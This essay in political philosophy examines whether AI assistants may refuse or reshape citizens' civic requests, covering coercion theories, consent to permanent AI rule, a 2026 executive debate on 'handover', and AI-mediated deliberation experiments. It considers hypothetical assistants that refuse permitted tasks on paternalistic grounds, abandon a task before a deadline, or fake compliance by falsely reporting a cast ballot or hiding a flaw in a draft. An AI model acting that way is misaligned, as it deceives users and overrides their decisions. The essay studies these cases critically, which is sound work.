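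Similar problems arise if an assistant has filled in a voter's ballot at three elections and its maker then changes the policy so that it now refuses. She is worse off than she had come to expect, but whether she is worse off than she ought to be depends on what she was entitled to expect, for instance because the company had promised notice of such changes. A new customer whom the assistant refused from the start would have no such complaint.

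The legal philosopher Alan Wertheimer uses a moral baseline, as Raz reportedly does. Wertheimer asks whether one person proposes to make another worse off than she ought to be, often by violating her rights, and whether this leaves her no reasonable choice but to give in. His account explains why an electricity company isn't coercing a customer when it warns that it will cut off her power unless she pays her bill, even though losing power would be unpleasant. But people disagree about what they owe one another, especially when someone needs help. Suppose a man at sea meets a drowning woman and demands an exorbitant sum to pull her out. If she has no right to an easy rescue, a moral baseline seems to imply that he has neither threatened nor coerced her.

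Critics object that this approach settles the moral question before deciding whether there is coercion. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing the gunman even if the threat is legitimate. The philosopher Scott Anderson therefore sets the moral question aside and ties coercion to the power to enforce decisions through force, violence or the threat of either. On that view, an assistant that declines to fill in a ballot is clearly not coercing the voter. Joan McGregor also avoids baselines, but her account of coercion in markets would count more refusals as coercive. She looks for cases where a person depends on a stronger party that can determine whether that person suffers some serious evil, and where the stronger party takes advantage of this.

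An AI company cannot choose whichever definition of coercion suits it. If it says it coerced nobody because it threatened nobody, it still has to explain what it owed its users. It may have wronged them in some other way, as someone who ignores a drowning woman wrongs her.

### The developer as coercer

Steingrüber and Baum define coercive power more broadly, as the power to restrict people's freedom to act as they wish. They distinguish it from authority, which gives people reasons to obey. A self-driving car that will not exceed a certain speed makes its passenger travel more slowly without ordering him to.

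When the assistant won't buy meat, any coercion would come from the developer and reach the user only through the assistant. Steingrüber and Baum think this could still be real coercion, just as an abusive partner can coerce someone by limiting what she can do with her bank account. But they say the claim that AI constraints can coerce people needs further argument.

If declining to help can be coercive at all, whether it is in a given case depends on the user's alternatives. A user whose assistant refuses to buy meat is not coerced if she can easily buy it herself or use an assistant with different constraints. Steingrüber and Baum compare her to someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan products, or whose bowling club requires men and women to dress differently. These places restrict what people can do there, but not elsewhere. The situation changes if shops or the law make one assistant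 the standard way to buy food and she can avoid it only with great difficulty, because her freedom to buy meat then depends on the developer's values.

The comparison fits the mayor well, because if one system refuses to write his document, he can use another or ask a lawyer. It fits the voter in the ballot case less well. The shopper can get what she wants from the butcher, but a voter who fills in her own ballot has to make the choice she wanted to avoid. Whether she has an alternative therefore depends on whether the freedom at issue is the freedom to vote or the freedom to hand over her vote. She keeps the freedom to vote. On Raz's account, being able to hand over her vote matters less, unless the arrangement is valuable or somebody owes it to her.

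To prevent coercion, Steingrüber and Baum suggest ensuring that several AIs with different constraints are always available. But the alternatives that keep a protective refusal from being coercive also make it less effective. In the example of the city whose council needs 2,000 attentive voters, a company with 30 percent of the market could not restore that number by itself. If its competitors adopted the same rule, the refusals might work, but the voters would have no alternative.

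This difficulty does not arise in every case. Some people would give up on delegating their votes if it took an hour to find a willing assistant, and that modest inconvenience might be enough to keep the council responsive. But if a rule works only because nobody can get around it, its defenders should accept that it may be coercive and justify it on that basis. They can use Raz's harm principle to do so in the many-voters case, since residents who still choose for themselves may be owed a city that their votes can influence. The principle does not show that companies, rather than a legislature, should impose the rule.

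Steingrüber and Baum also doubt there is a simple way to justify coercion through AI. People could appeal to the correct moral constraints if they knew for certain what those were, but reasonable people disagree about this. Letting everyone affected decide together might provide a political justification, but someone would first have to justify the rules of that procedure, and the few constraints everyone could accept might be too weak to regulate AI effectively. They also consider letting experts weigh rival moral theories by their credibility, and suggest that combining expert judgment with public participation may work best.

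### Open refusals and dependence

When one assistant among many openly declines to fill in a voter's ballot, it neither coerces nor manipulates her. She knows it has refused and can go to a competitor. Even if the refusal is paternalistic, it involves no threat and barely changes her options.

If only one system is available, whether its refusal is coercive depends largely on why there is no other. Suppose a city accepts objections to building plans only through its official assistant, which refuses to help people write them because the city wants residents to speak in their own words. Someone who can barely read may be unable to object at all. She has no reasonable alternative, and if the city owes her a way to be heard, she is worse off than she should be. This is coercive in Steingrüber and Baum's sense, because the city has made the assistant compulsory and the assistant's constraints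 prevent her from doing what she wants. On Raz's definition, the city also harms her.

A company that built the first voting assistant would be in a different position. Nobody could use one before, and the company may owe nobody access to it. If the company declines to switch on the voting feature, people still have the choices they already had. McGregor would reach much the same conclusion for most voters, since having to fill in one's own ballot is not a serious evil. She might conclude otherwise about the blind voter if no other system were available and the voter therefore could not vote at all.

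The company would be more open to criticism if it had created the monopoly itself. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagines a destitute person on an island who accepts work for very little pay. Zimmerman thinks the offer is coercive if the employer stops people from building boats to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the coercion lies in blocking the boats rather than in the offer, but the employer is responsible for the coercion on either view. A company that used its power to keep rival assistants off the market would likewise be partly responsible for its users' lack of alternatives, even if it had good reasons for refusing their requests.

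### Stopping halfway

An assistant can also leave someone without alternatives by accepting a task and then abandoning it. Suppose a conservation group asks an assistant to prepare comments from 3,000 members on a plan to clear a forest. The assistant completes half of them, then stops an hour before the deadline because it judges that so many machine-written comments will drown out other residents. The group could have used another assistant that morning, or asked its members to write for themselves, but now it is too late.

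The group is worse off than if the assistant had refused at the start. The assistant led the group to rely on it by accepting the task, so the group has a much better claim to its help than a stranger would. The notes to the Stanford encyclopedia's entry say that a threat to break a contract could presumably count as a threat to make someone worse off than she ought to be, but leave open whether a threat to break a promise could too. An assistant's agreement to do a task may not quite be a contract or a promise, especially if the assistant's maker reserved the right to stop at any time.

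An assistant that merely stops helping does not coerce the group on Nozick's account, since it demands nothing. It may coerce the group in Steingrüber and Baum's broader sense, because the group can no longer do what it wanted, even if many other assistants are on the market. The assistant would be coercive in the narrower sense too if it offered to finish only if every member first wrote a paragraph of her own. It would then be threatening to withhold help that the group had good reason to count on and had no time to replace.

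Sometimes an assistant learns only partway through what a task is for. The mayor might begin by asking for help with an ordinary budget procedure and add the clause abolishing review in the final draft. He could hardly claim a right to help with a clause he had not mentioned. But the assistant could still return the work it had done, say plainly that it would not write the clause, and leave him as able to go elsewhere as before. The conservation group told the assistant everything at the outset, so the group deserved an answer then, or at least enough warning to finish the comments itself.

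### Pretending to comply

An assistant that pretends to comply is manipulating its user. It might falsely tell the voter that it has cast her ballot, hoping that she will find out and take more interest in politics. Or it might give the mayor a draft with a hidden flaw so that a court will strike the rule down. Neither is coercion as philosophers usually define it, since the assistant uses neither force nor threats. The Stanford encyclopedia's entry on coercion similarly says that giving someone a false warning arguably violates her autonomy but seems different from coercing her.

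For Raz this is still an invasion of autonomy. Burra notes that Raz thinks manipulation can invade a person's autonomy without reducing her options. The mayor can still telephone a lawyer, but he doesn't because he believes the draft is sound. Competition between assistants therefore doesn't protect him, although it would have protected him from an open refusal. The voter is even worse off, because she loses a vote she could have cast herself if the assistant had told her the truth.

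A defender of the trick could argue that if preventing harm can justify coercing the mayor, it can also justify deceiving him. Raz's principle does not obviously exclude this, and the trick has a practical advantage, since the mayor would respond to an open refusal by going to another drafter. But the assistant gains that advantage only by keeping him ignorant, and the trick may not even protect the residents. If the court overlooks the flaw, the city will have a rule, written by the assistant, that puts its budget beyond review.

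## Does consent remove the objection to giving up control?

In the charter case, an AI system can say it is refusing for the sake of residents who never agreed to lose control of their budget. It could not say this if all the residents had asked for a machine to govern them permanently. Philosophers have long debated a similar case, in which one person asks to sell himself into slavery.

### Mill on selling oneself

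In the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), Mill notes that England and most other countries he considers civilised treat a contract to become a slave as void. He approves, although he also thinks society should leave competent adults alone in matters that concern only themselves. He would leave them alone because a man's choice of a way of life is evidence that he finds it desirable, or at least bearable, and because he will usually do best by pursuing his good in his own way. Someone who stays in a hard job keeps providing this evidence, whereas a slave who stays does not, because he cannot leave. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of his liberty, and so defeats the purpose of letting him decide for himself.

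Mill presents the slavery contract as a case in which the law releases people from an agreement because it injures them. Any paternalism comes when the man signs, because he wants to make himself unable to change his mind and the law will not let him. The law does not stop him from moving into someone's house and obeying every order. Courts only refuse to send him back when he wants to leave, and by then they are following his present wishes over his earlier ones. But he might have a sensible reason for wanting to bind himself, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. To answer him, Mill has to say that the man's good or his future freedom matters more than his wish to bind himself for life, and both answers are paternalistic.

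Mill's argument gives the assistant little reason to refuse in the ballot case, because the voter can cancel her instruction before any election. Her decision to continue is the kind of evidence that Mill thinks a slave cannot give. If she also told the assistant to ignore any later attempt to cancel, an assistant that followed Mill could still fill in her ballots and refuse only that second instruction.

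### Locke on power that nobody has

In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke argues that nobody can give away more power than he has. Locke holds that people belong to God, who made them, so they have no absolute power over their own lives to transfer to a master or a king. This argument does not depend on what is good for the would-be slave. He is like a tenant trying to sell the house he rents, and someone who refuses to buy it is respecting the landlord's rights, whatever the sale would do for the tenant.

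Locke's argument avoids paternalism only because it gives God the prior claim. A secular version must name someone else with a claim on the person's freedom, such as his children or fellow citizens, and the objection then rests on their claim. If the only objection is that slavery would be terrible for him, the argument is paternalistic. Locke's argument is also narrow, because the absolute power he means includes the power to kill. He accepts that people may sell themselves into drudgery. An AI that set a city's budget would not have the power to kill anyone, but one that commanded a country's army and police might.

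Locke's remarks about legislatures are more useful in the charter case. He says the people give a legislature the power to make laws but not to make other legislators, so it may not hand lawmaking to anyone else. By the same reasoning, a mayor and council may not give away the residents' control of the budget. An AI system can refuse to help them on this ground without judging what is good for the mayor or the residents. The argument no longer applies if the residents approve the transfer themselves. Locke even allows a people to set up a monarchy, provided they keep the power to remove a ruler who betrays their trust.

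### Pettit on consent to domination

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit denies that consent makes power non-arbitrary. He argues that people must be able to contest a power effectively for as long as they are under it. People can agree to a relationship and still have no way to contest what the stronger party does to them later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who cannot meet their basic needs may submit to the arbitrary power of exploitative employers. Republicans therefore favour public provision for those needs. On Pettit's account, an employer would have the same power over a rich man who signed the same employment contract on a whim as over a poor one.

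Pettit's claim implies that a consenting slave is unfree, but not that anyone may stop him from becoming a slave. People can knowingly give up some freedom for something they value more, and republicans have not settled how much non-domination should count against other goods. An argument for refusing therefore needs a further premise, either that the arrangement would endanger other people or that the person should keep his freedom whether he wants it or not. The first might apply to a worker who accepts humiliating terms, since this may make it harder for the next applicant to reject them. The second is paternalistic on most definitions.

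Republicans can also question whether a good arrangement needs to include unchecked power. The encyclopedia considers the objection that parents have arbitrary power over their children, yet family life is extremely valuable. It replies that a relationship can be valuable even if some parts of it are not, and points out that giving children legal rights was an improvement. Similarly, an AI government that worked well might work just as well if people could end it, since they could keep every benefit by never using that power. The main exception is a people that wants to give up this power because it expects to panic in a crisis.

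### Power that people can take back

Suppose a country votes to let an AI run its government for four years, after which the arrangement ends unless voters renew it. Each renewal would provide some of the evidence that Mill thinks a slave's continued service cannot provide, since opponents can campaign to end the arrangement and people who have since come of age can vote. If nobody could challenge the AI's decisions during the four years, Pettit would still object to its power, as he would to that of an elected government that no court could restrain. But an AI that refused to help with any such plan, even one that allowed appeals, would need a stronger reason. It might believe that voters could not end the arrangement in practice, or that people ought to govern themselves even if they would rather not.

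A transfer of control to an AI can be easier or harder to reverse. If 600,000 of a country's million voters want to end it, they succeed under a simple majority rule but fail if the constitution requires two-thirds. If the AI must also agree, voters can't end it on their own, however many of them want to. Even under a simple majority rule, voters may have little choice after 30 years if nobody remembers how to run the treasury and returning to human government could leave pensions unpaid for months. They might then keep renewing an arrangement they would leave if leaving were easier. An AI system asked to draft such a plan should therefore consider whether officials will keep enough staff and skills to take over again, as well as what the repeal clause says.

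Newfoundland, then a self-governing dominion, provides a partial precedent. In 1933, when the country was close to bankruptcy, its legislature voted to suspend self-government, and from the following year commissioners appointed by Britain ran the country. The legislature held no referendum on the suspension, so voters had not directly agreed to it. But the loss was temporary, and voters eventually decided what would replace the commission. In 1948, they narrowly chose to join Canada rather than resume governing themselves. This was possible partly because Britain was willing to give up its power, and people could not count on an AI that nobody could remove to do the same.

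An AI system can often help with a transfer of control while refusing to make it permanent. It could draft the whole plan with a four-year limit but decline to write a clause removing that limit. Voters would get the government they want now and keep the power to change it later, so this partial refusal is much easier to defend than a complete one.

### A people that gives up its government

Suppose 700,000 of the million voters approve a constitution giving all lawmaking power to an AI, with no way to repeal it. Their government asks another AI system to draft the detailed legislation.

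The system could refuse for the sake of the 300,000 who voted against the plan. Majorities bind minorities on many other matters, but the losers can usually try to win the next vote, and here there would be no next vote. Refusing for this reason is not paternalistic, because the minority do not want the transfer and the majority would be restrained for the minority's benefit. If the transfer were revocable, this reason would mostly disappear, since the minority would have lost an ordinary political contest.

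Even if all million voters approve, someone who is 17 on the day of the referendum will soon be an adult living under an arrangement she had no say in. Parents make many decisions for their children, but a grown child can usually undo them, for instance by leaving her parents' religion. Locke held that a father's promises cannot bind his children once they are adults. Newcomers' consent varies more. A migrant who knows about the constitution and has other places to go may have consented to it more clearly than most people consent to their own, while a refugee with nowhere else to go has hardly consented at all. The country could let each new adult and newcomer vote regularly on whether to end the arrangement, but the transfer would then no longer be permanent.

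Suppose the country has no children yet and admits no newcomers, but expects later generations. Those generations would be born subject to a ruler they could never remove, as the children of a kind master's slaves are. Every constitution affects people who are not yet born, but most give them some way to amend it.

It is harder to say that the transfer would harm these people. A different form of government would change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. The people alive in 200 years might owe their existence to the transfer, so they could not say it had made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It matters less for Pettit, who objects to the power a ruler has over people, however their lives compare with the alternative. Raz can also avoid it if he holds that people harm someone whenever they deny her something she is due. But he would then need to show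 that future people are due a say in their government. If they are, an AI system has a reason to refuse the permanent transfer even though every living person wants it.

### When everyone agrees

The last hypothetical case leaves out future people too. In a remote settlement, 500 elderly people have no children and expect no one to join them. After long discussion, they all ask an AI to govern them for the rest of their lives, with no way to reverse the decision.

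Mill says that people may settle by mutual agreement whatever concerns only themselves, and that this causes no difficulty "so long as the will of all the persons implicated remains unaltered". In the settlement, the difficulty would begin when someone changed her mind. It is more natural to say that she took a risk with her own future, and that an AI system that refused to let her take it would be protecting her from herself. If her later self counted as another outsider whom the system should protect, every long-term promise would impose a burden on a stranger.

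The AI system might doubt whether the settlers understand what they are asking for. Mill argues that if a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, anyone may stop him by force, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the danger is uncertain and he knows about it, others may only warn him, unless he is a child or unable to think clearly. The system could likewise explain the risks and ask the settlers to vote again in a year. If they still want the arrangement after that vote, this reason for holding back no longer applies.

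The company whose AI would govern still has a different reason to refuse. If a man offers himself as a slave, the person he asks can decline because she does not want to be anyone's master, without claiming to know what is good for him. This extends Shiffrin's point about courts that decline to enforce grossly unfair contracts. The company could similarly refuse to provide the settlers with a ruler. But this reason applies mainly to the prospective ruler, and less clearly to a system that is only asked to proofread the constitution. It also gives a company no right to stop another from accepting the job, and it fails if the company objects only because being ruled would be bad for the settlers.

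Raz's theory offers a perfectionist reason to object, since the settlers' lives may be poorer without self-government. Even this reason is fairly weak, because they could still have friendships, gardens and much else worth choosing, and Raz does not require people to take up every valuable option. The reason would be stronger if taking part in self-government were central to any good human life, as civic humanists believe. An AI system might instead object that domination is wrong even when it is bad for nobody. That objection is moralist rather than paternalist, and it gives the settlers no better explanation of why their agreement should not count.

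So if the settlers all consent, the only reasons left to refuse are paternalistic, perfectionist or moralistic, apart from a company's unwillingness to rule. Pettit's account still implies that they would be dominated, but it does not show that anyone may prevent this on their behalf.

### The right to decide how to be governed

Opponents of protective refusals can argue that consent matters even when a people has children and descendants, because self-government includes deciding how to be governed. Peoples have established monarchies, merged with their neighbours and let unelected bankers set interest rates. Germany's constitution even places some of its principles beyond amendment. Suppose a people debates government by AI for ten years and approves it by large majorities in three referendums. If the only capable AI systems refuse to help, the companies behind them have overruled the most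 considered decision the people has ever made. They also leave the people under human officials it has voted to replace, who may be corrupt or dominate it in their own way.

On this view, the companies that refuse resemble the empire that governs its colony lightly. They let the people decide everything except the question the companies care about most, and the people never agreed to that veto. The companies can't answer this objection by saying that the veto is for the sake of the people's freedom, since an empire could say the same.

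A defender of the refusal might answer that the people really wants to govern itself, even if it votes in referendums to give up control. Berlin warned against this kind of answer. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that coercing someone for his own good may sometimes benefit him, but objects to the further claim that he has unknowingly willed it and so is not being coerced. A company that refuses a people's settled choice should at least admit that it is doing so.

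A more convincing reply is that the right to decide how to be governed belongs to a people over time, including members who cannot vote yet. One generation can exercise this right without being entitled to end it for later generations. Most contemporary republicans also reject the populist idea that laws are legitimate only if they express the people's collective will. They care more about whether people can keep challenging what their government does, which a single referendum cannot guarantee, however large the majority.

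This reply also deals with most of the precedents. Germany's unamendable principles include democracy itself, so they protect the choice that a permanent transfer would remove. When a country merges with its neighbour, its citizens can normally vote in the merged country. Absolute monarchy is a closer precedent, but subjects have overthrown many kings, whereas people might have no chance of overthrowing a superintelligent AI.

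The reply is much weaker when people can take the transfer back. If voters clearly approve such a transfer, protect minorities and keep the practical ability to end it, refusing to help overrides their self-government more than it protects it. The opposing view also seems right about the settlement of 500. It fails mainly when applied to permanent transfers that would bind people who have not agreed to them, and any real country has such people.

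### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 AI executives argued publicly about whether humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios on 25 November that many people at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, thought it should. Her sources said some employees believed people should in many cases hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Supporters argue that if self-driving cars prove safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, and that if AI likewise prevents disasters better than any person can, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

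Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that people should never trade away legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared the issue to old arguments for autocracy and said that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but said his views were mixed on letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He also thought limits might make sense on AI that develops more powerful AI by itself (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

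Commentators disagreed about whether Amodei's denial matched his record. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that he had not addressed his earlier remarks, including a statement in February that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Axios stood by its original report, but that report had also quoted him as saying that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer that Amodei supported a handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

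Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks works well for driving a car. It is harder to apply to a possibility he raised in a 2024 essay, that AI systems might distribute economic resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He suggested that the criteria could derive from human values, but deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. The distinction also differs from the one between revocable and permanent transfers. A city could let an AI set its budget for one year and then take the job back, while a society that automated thousands of separate tasks might lose the ability to do them itself.

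His rivals also rejected a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. The writer Scott Alexander has defended a version of the idea more openly. In a passage quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), he says that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction for itself and humanity. Teslo finds it hard to see where most of humanity would consent to this. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted to build such AI, and that a legitimate democratic process would have started with the question of whether to build it.

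Even a vote in favour might not be good evidence that people wanted the result. Teslo describes someone at a large AI company who expects AI to rule humanity permanently. He does not prefer this, but he sees no other option after superintelligence and is more afraid that everyone will die. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball told an audience that people in the industry share what he calls a "silent consensus" that AI will sideline humans because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. The only plan Mowshowitz knows of that is better than a handover is not building superintelligence.

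If voters had to choose between rule by AI and extinction, their choice of AI would show only that they preferred it to death. Similarly, a drowning woman who agrees to pay an exorbitant sum for her rescue shows only that she prefers paying it to drowning. An AI company that had helped to remove the other options would also have a weak claim to be following the people's wishes. It would be more like the employer in Zimmerman's example, who stops people from leaving an island and then offers them badly paid work.

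## May citizens hand civic work to AI?

Citizens who ask an AI to summarise the council's papers, write to a planning committee or tell them which candidate suits them best are handing over part of their civic work. Such requests are far more likely than asking an AI to govern the country. Whether citizens lose anything valuable by making them depends on why civic work matters. Civic humanists believe that taking part in self-government is in itself central to a good human life, while instrumental republicans value it because it protects people from domination.

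### Taking part as an end and as a means

Civic humanists draw on Aristotle and the Greek city-state. Hannah Arendt argued in *The Human Condition* (1958) that people show who they are by speaking and acting among equals. In *The Machiavellian Moment* (1975), the historian J. G. A. Pocock traced a similar ideal of active citizenship from Aristotle through Renaissance Florence to the American founding. The political philosopher Michael Sandel holds that people are free when they share in self-government, which includes deliberating with fellow citizens about the common good.

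On this view, residents who delegate their political work lose something even if their city gets better roads and schools. Someone who wants to play the piano gains nothing by sending someone else to her lessons. Raz treats citizenship as one valuable option among many, so people can replace it with another option. A civic humanist thinks a life without it lacks something that friendship or gardening cannot supply.

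According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that nobody can recreate the Greek city in a mass democracy whose citizens reasonably disagree about how to live. The ideal also favours people who are good at politics. Arendt thought that in a well-ordered republic only a politically virtuous elite would have the right to be heard. An AI assistant could reduce this inequality by helping a shy resident prepare to speak, but not by speaking for her.

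Quentin Skinner and Pettit trace republicanism to Roman law, which sharply divided free citizens from slaves. They regard voting, debate and public service as tools for keeping people free, a view that John Rawls found compatible with his liberalism. On this account, laws and institutions make people free, and good citizens help to create and maintain them. If an AI could do some of this civic work equally well, an instrumental republican would have no reason to regret handing it over.

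### Constant's stewards

In his 1819 lecture *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*, the French politician and writer Benjamin Constant compared two kinds of freedom. The citizens of ancient republics debated war and peace in the public square and put their officials on trial. But the community also controlled their private lives, so closely that a Spartan musician could not add a string to his lyre without offending the authorities. Modern people mainly want the security to live as they like. Levy (2019) explains in *Two Hundred Years of the Liberty of the Moderns* that Constant thought the ancient ideal had inspired much of the ideology of the French Revolution and was bound to fail in modern times.

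Constant gave several reasons for the change. One person's vote has no perceptible effect in a large country, and commerce keeps people busy and offers them other pleasures. Modern citizens also have no slaves to work while they debate, and without slavery, he said, 20,000 Athenians could never have spent every day in the public square. AI could remove this last obstacle by doing much of people's work, leaving them time for politics. But a single vote would still have very little effect, so they might prefer to have AI do the politics too.

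Constant's solution was representative government, which he compared to managing an estate: "Poor men look after their own business; rich men hire stewards." Sensible landowners watch their stewards and learn enough about the estate to judge their work. Constant thought citizens should likewise watch their representatives constantly and be able to dismiss them at fairly short intervals. He compared giving up political liberty to living on the first floor and not caring that the house stands on sand. Yet he feared that people absorbed in private life would "surrender our right to share in political power too easily", and that rulers would gladly encourage them by promising to take care of their happiness.

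With very little effort, a citizen who would never have opened a council paper can have an AI assistant read every one for her, as a steward would. But the assistant is hard to supervise. A landowner can check on his steward by walking round his fields, while a voter who relies on one assistant both to act for her and to tell her about politics has no separate source to check it against. The voter in the ballot case can still dismiss her assistant, as Constant demanded, but she lacks the information she would need to judge when to do so.

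Constant ended with an argument closer to civic humanism. He denied that happiness is people's only aim and called political liberty the most effective means of developing their abilities. A perfect steward could protect an estate without developing its owner's abilities. But Constant also thought modern liberty was more valuable when politics left more time for private life, so he offers no support for the view that citizens should do all their civic work themselves.

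### Why protection depends on active citizens

Instrumental republicans cannot leave everything to well-designed institutions. No set of rules covers every case, so courts and public agencies must use judgment, and legislatures have wide discretion over the rules themselves. Pettit's disciplinary and contestatory controls are meant to restrain this discretion, but they do little if nobody reads officials' reasons or challenges their decisions.

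Pettit thinks ordinary people are capable of the "contestatory vigilance" that is needed, because their own interests prompt them to it. Tenants, for example, watch the housing department, and anglers watch the river. If enough such groups present their concerns as matters for everyone, no citizen has to keep track of everything the government does.

Costa (2023), in *Civic virtue in non-ideal republics*, thinks this asks too little. Republicans usually say that civic virtue keeps good institutions stable by resisting corruption. Costa argues that its more basic function is to correct institutions, because only some kinds of stability are worth preserving. Many historical republics were free only for men with property. Suffragists and civil rights campaigners improved such states by disrupting them, which took courage and persistence well beyond what self-interest usually produces. They could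 not have relied on existing social norms instead, because many of those norms supported the exclusion.

On this argument, automated vigilance can stabilise an unjust institution without correcting it. In a country where only men could vote, an AI monitor that checked elections against the law would have reported any polling station that let women vote. An AI system could also help reformers, for instance by finding that a city repairs roads more slowly in poor districts. But somebody must then decide that this is unjust and persuade others, including people who benefit from it.

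Costa thinks people can put other pursuits before activism and still be good enough citizens if they support the right causes when called upon. But it matters who stays active, because people who do not suffer a form of domination often fail to notice it. In the earlier example of a city that needs 2,000 attentive voters, the city could have all 2,000 and its council could still neglect a district where none of them lived.

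### Seven kinds of civic work

The two theories differ on what a citizen should delegate. The civic humanist column shows where she would lose something by delegating more, but that loss alone does not give an AI system a reason to refuse her.

| Civic work | What a civic humanist would let an AI do | What an instrumental republican would let an AI do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Find and explain material, leaving the citizen to judge it | Most of the work, if people can check it against other sources |
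| Drafting comments | Help express a view the citizen has worked out | Write the whole comment, if it reports a real person's concern |
| Deliberating | Help people understand one another | Represent absent people who can inspect and correct it |
| Voting | Advise | Prepare a ballot that the voter can check and change |
| Monitoring officials | Help residents who are keeping watch | Most of the searching, if people can test and act on the results |
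| Contesting decisions | Help the citizen prepare her own case | Bring the case for her, if she agrees and someone independent hears it |
| Holding office | Advise the person who holds it | Carry out limited tasks under officials whom people can remove |

Finding information and writing comments are the easiest civic tasks to delegate. A tenant whose landlord has cut off her heating may not know which committee to write to or how to phrase a complaint. If an assistant finds the committee and writes the letter, an instrumental republican should approve, because more people can now challenge those with power over them. A civic humanist can approve too, since the tenant is raising a grievance of her own in public. They would disagree about a resident with no opinion on a planning dispute who asks the assistant to choose a position and submit it. The civic humanist would say that the resident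 has taken no part in the dispute. The instrumental republican would object mainly if so many people did this that officials could no longer tell which concerns were real.

Refusing such requests would often achieve little by either standard. A resident whose assistant won't summarise the council's papers may stop following the council. An assistant could instead give her the summary along with its sources and what the other side says, which helps her judge for herself and makes the assistant's mistakes easier to catch.

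### Deliberation with a machine in the middle

The best-known experiment with AI in deliberation is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Google DeepMind researchers and their collaborators built it to find common ground between people who disagree. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes. The participants then rank the leading statements themselves and criticise the winner. The machine revises it in response, and they vote again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

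Participants endorsed the machine's statements more highly than those written by people acting as mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 percent preferred the machine's statements. Groups were also less divided afterwards, and the results held in a demographically representative British sample. The first statements weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion, while the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more than their share.

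The participants in this experiment still wrote, criticised and voted, so the machine replaced the mediator but left most of the participants' work to them. An instrumental republican could welcome that. The main worry is that an agreed statement may obscure the complaint of a few people who have most to fear from a decision. The extra weight given to minorities is reassuring, but it was observed in very small groups. Tessler and colleagues accept that statements designed to please thousands might be short and bland, and that people would struggle to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included invented ones. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten and combining the results in stages, so that people can inspect each statement along the way.

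A civic humanist has more to regret, because the participants never talk to one another. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that participants may therefore miss some of the trust and empathy that people build face to face. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, since Habermas did not think discussion should be organised to produce agreement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine looks for agreement among people who are already informed about the issue, so somebody else has to inform them.

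*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), another experiment, is a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users, who don't have to join the discussions themselves. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It then joins discussions at intervals she has set, writes an opinion for her, ranks the proposed group statements and sometimes proposes one. The user can edit any of this, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows her the agent's action that an AI judge rates as most likely to have misrepresented her.

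When Low and colleagues analysed the site, it had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. They found that opinions in the same discussion were more alike when agents wrote them from their notes (an average similarity of 0.745, where the maximum is 1) than when they followed an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike, and longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive.

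This suggests that the agents' opinions partly reflected their models instead of their users. The evidence is limited, because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and users who sit through one may already have more distinctive views. Still, the finding matters to an instrumental republican, because a council might hear from thousands of agents and learn little about what residents want. The missing views could be the unusual complaints that vigilance is supposed to bring to light. The interview helps on both theories, because it gives the agent better information and makes the user think about the question.

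### Votes that software predicts or casts

Both systems use a kind of artificial voting. The Habermas Machine predicts people's rankings to decide which statements to show them, and they can then reject its choice. Habermolt's agents submit rankings that count until their users change them. Low and colleagues describe work by Jarrett and colleagues, who say that an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached with that person present. Jarrett and colleagues found that specially trained language models could come close to this in tasks where a group seeks consensus. None of these experiments replaced ballots in a public election.

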